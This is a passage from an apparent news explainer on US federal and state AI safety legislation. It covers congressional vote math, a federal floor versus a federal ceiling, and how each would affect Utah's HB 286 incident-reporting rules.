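Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan could probably pass a federal floor in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. It would then need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump wants to remove the differences between states, which a floor would leave in place. A federal ceiling might win more Republicans but lose Democrats who want to protect state laws.

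The industry isn't united either. In late November, Anthropic reportedly split with Google and OpenAI over a safety bill.

States may act before Congress does. The elections gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and new attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In Utah, Fiefia won a state Senate seat and plans to bring back his bill in 2027.

A federal ceiling would override more of Utah's HB 286 than a federal floor would. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block the law's requirements for public safety plans and incident reports but leave its child protection rules alone. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could also keep any safety rules stricter than the federal ones. But the federal limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents would replace Utah's 15-day deadline, if the revised bill keeps that limit.
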